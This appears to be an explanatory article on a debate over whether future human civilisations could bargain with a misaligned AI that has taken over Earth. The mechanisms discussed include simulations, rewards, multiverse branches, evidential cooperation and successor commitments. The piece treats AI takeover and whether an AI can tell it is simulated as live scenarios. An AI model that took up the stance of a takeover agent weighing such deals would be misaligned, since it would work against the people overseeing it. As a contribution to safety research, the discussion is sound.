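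For some AIs, it makes no difference whether they can tell if they are in a simulation. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, in any world, only has to compare what it gives up in the worlds it controls with what people give it elsewhere. It would value a million simulations that each get it ten planets the same as one that gets it ten million. Greenblatt therefore argued that the successors don't need simulations if they can predict the AI accurately in some other way. Matolcsi accepts this, but would still run them in case the first AI to take over doesn't reason this way.

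The number of simulations matters to an AI that cares only about its own survival or reward, because it affects how likely the AI is to be in one. But a victorious AI could also simulate its earlier self and reward the copies that ignored the human offer. This resembles Elga's "brain race". Matolcsi replies that the payments take up more resources than the simulations, and that some humans would give up much more for the Earth than a paperclip maximiser would.

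Soares also regards the offer to this type of AI as a threat, since people would be creating copies and making things go badly for any that refuse. Matolcsi wants every simulated AI to be glad that it exists, so even those that refuse get a server. Whether the proposal is an offer or a threat depends on what the copy's situation is compared with. A copy with a server may be better off than if nobody had created it, but worse off than if its creators had left it alone to take over its world.

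### Whether anyone would be there to pay

Matolcsi and Soares discuss the successful worlds as branches of a quantum multiverse. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch.

Soares pointed out that a 20% chance of success doesn't mean that people succeed in 20% of branches. Someone might give that figure because they don't know how hard the problem is, even though people succeed in nearly every branch or in almost none. If a doomed civilisation would have needed 75 lucky quantum coin tosses to succeed, only about one branch in 40 billion trillion succeeds. Even if the survivors gave away everything they had, it wouldn't be enough to compensate for a single star.

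Greenblatt and Matolcsi replied that history is too chaotic for success to be this rare. If one researcher's work reduces the risk by one part in ten billion, and a single quantum event decided whether that researcher was born, events like this alone would make success far more common than Soares's figure implies.

Soares agreed that 75 coin tosses would very likely be enough if they started changing history 50 years earlier, because different people would be born, but he doubted that they would be enough in the last few years before a takeover. Civilisations that branched off earlier are more likely to include successes, but they have less in common with the people in any particular failed world and many more failed worlds to consider.

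Greenblatt suggested that alien civilisations could also contribute resources to such a deal. In a simplified example, three planets each face an independent 50% chance of takeover, and each would give up a thousandth of its future resources to avoid being wiped out. If the planets that avoid takeover give up resources to save the others, everyone is spared unless all three are taken over. Each planet's chance of escaping destruction rises from 50% to 87.5%.

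The arrangement helps nobody, though, if the three always succeed or fail together. Soares expects failures to be strongly correlated and thinks competent civilisations would decline to join. He compares humanity to a lifelong smoker with a large tumour who asks healthy people to share an insurance policy. Greenblatt replies that civilisations would want to agree before learning how competent they were, and that an updateless agent would honour the agreement afterwards.

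The survivors might also lose interest once they were safe. One commenter compared Matolcsi's pledge to a child's vow to spend all their money on comic books and action figures when they grow up. Matolcsi thought an adult might well keep such a vow if it took only a hundred-millionth of their money. After the discussion, he promised only to argue for the scheme and contribute to it if nobody had found a serious reason against it.

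Someone who simply wants as much value as possible may also see giving up ten planets to save one as a waste. The deal could still work if people remained free to use their resources as they liked, because a small minority could give up enough planets. Other commenters asked why the successors wouldn't just simulate the people who had died and let them live on in the successful world, which might be easier than making a deal with their killers.

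### Competing offers

Other civilisations and AIs could also make offers. In one of Soares's examples, an AI in another branch offers to make two planets' worth of paperclips in exchange for one planet's worth of staples. If that branch carries more weight than the human one, the paperclip maximiser might prefer that AI's offer.

The many-gods problem is less severe here than it was for threats, because an AI can accept several trades at once. It could leave the Earth to people and still make staples on Mars. Offers compete directly only if they concern the same resources. Matolcsi argues that few distant bidders would care about the Earth in particular, while many humans would give up ten planets or more to save it. A bidder who only wants more matter would never give up more than one planet for another.

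However, he can't rule out that an AI would imagine so many possible simulators that it gave no special weight to human ones. Soares still thinks that if anyone traded for humanity's survival, it would more likely be aliens in the same universe, who might want copies of human minds for their own purposes. He expects that outcome to be strange rather than pleasant.

### Whether people's choices are linked to a distant AI's

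Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) could support a deal without simulations or conditional rewards. If people's choice to give some weight to an AI's values is evidence that distant AIs give some weight to human values, both sides could gain.

In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden argues that ECL gives people a reason to care somewhat more about what misaligned AIs want, but does not greatly reduce the value of alignment work. Finnveden discusses distant aliens separately in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, which tentatively estimates that cooperation with naturally evolved aliens makes such interventions 1.5 to 10 times as important. It also suggests trying to make any misaligned AI sympathetic to ECL.

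The link between people and AIs could easily be too weak for a deal. DiGiovanni's argument that agents correlate mainly with those who share their values is especially relevant here, since a misaligned AI by definition doesn't share people's values. But leverage might make up for this. Suppose, for illustration, that people value the survival of everyone on Earth as much as 1% of the universe, and that an AI can secure that survival by giving up one part in 100 million of the universe. The AI's leverage at helping people is then a million. If people's leverage at helping the AI is 1, Finnveden's condition for large populations holds as long as each side has more than a thousandth as much influence on the other as on its own kind.

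For people who value only the total amount of resources in good hands, the AI's leverage is about 1 as well, and the deal fails. People who want to protect particular lives therefore have much more to gain from ECL than those who want to fill the universe with as much value as possible.

### Leaving the promise to successors

Someone who takes Roko's threat seriously has to decide whether to comply while knowing almost nothing about the AI. Under Matolcsi's scheme, by contrast, nobody today has to identify the right AI or pay anything. Payments would fall due only after people had succeeded, when their successors could study AIs in detail, settle the disputed questions in decision theory and abandon the scheme if it turned out to be a mistake.

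Waiting does not help with threats in the same way. The successors could threaten simulated AIs instead of rewarding them, but a capable AI would have the usual reasons to refuse. Matolcsi opposes such threats, mainly on moral grounds. The successors have to keep a promise only if the AI accepts the deal, so if it ignores the promise, they lose only the resources they spent on the simulations. If an AI ignores a threat, they must also spend resources to carry it out.

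Leaving the decision to successors also leaves them free not to honor the deal, and an AI that expects this has less reason to spare anyone. One commenter advised Matolcsi to commit only to thinking carefully about the scheme later, because a firm commitment now might expose people to acausal blackmail that they don't yet understand. Matolcsi worried that his future self, no longer in danger, would think carefully and conclude that he needn't honor the deal.

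Better information can remove the reason to reward an AI. Finnveden notes that agents that follow EDT can influence only what they have not yet learned. Successors who already knew what an AI had done would therefore reward it only if they were altruistic, valued keeping promises, or followed a policy they would have chosen before they knew the outcome. People today could try to pass on these values, but they can't guarantee that their successors will keep them.

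The proposal is also no substitute for preventing an AI takeover. The critic who warned about rival AIs described such trades as a multiplier on success, since people can offer only what they control in the worlds where things go well. Matolcsi agrees that prevention should remain the priority. He has since said that he would write much of the proposal differently, but he still sees deals between nearby branches as a workable first step towards broader cooperation. The discussion continued in February 2026 with a LessWrong post, which linked to his, about whether AIs that seek reward would respond to distant incentives at all.
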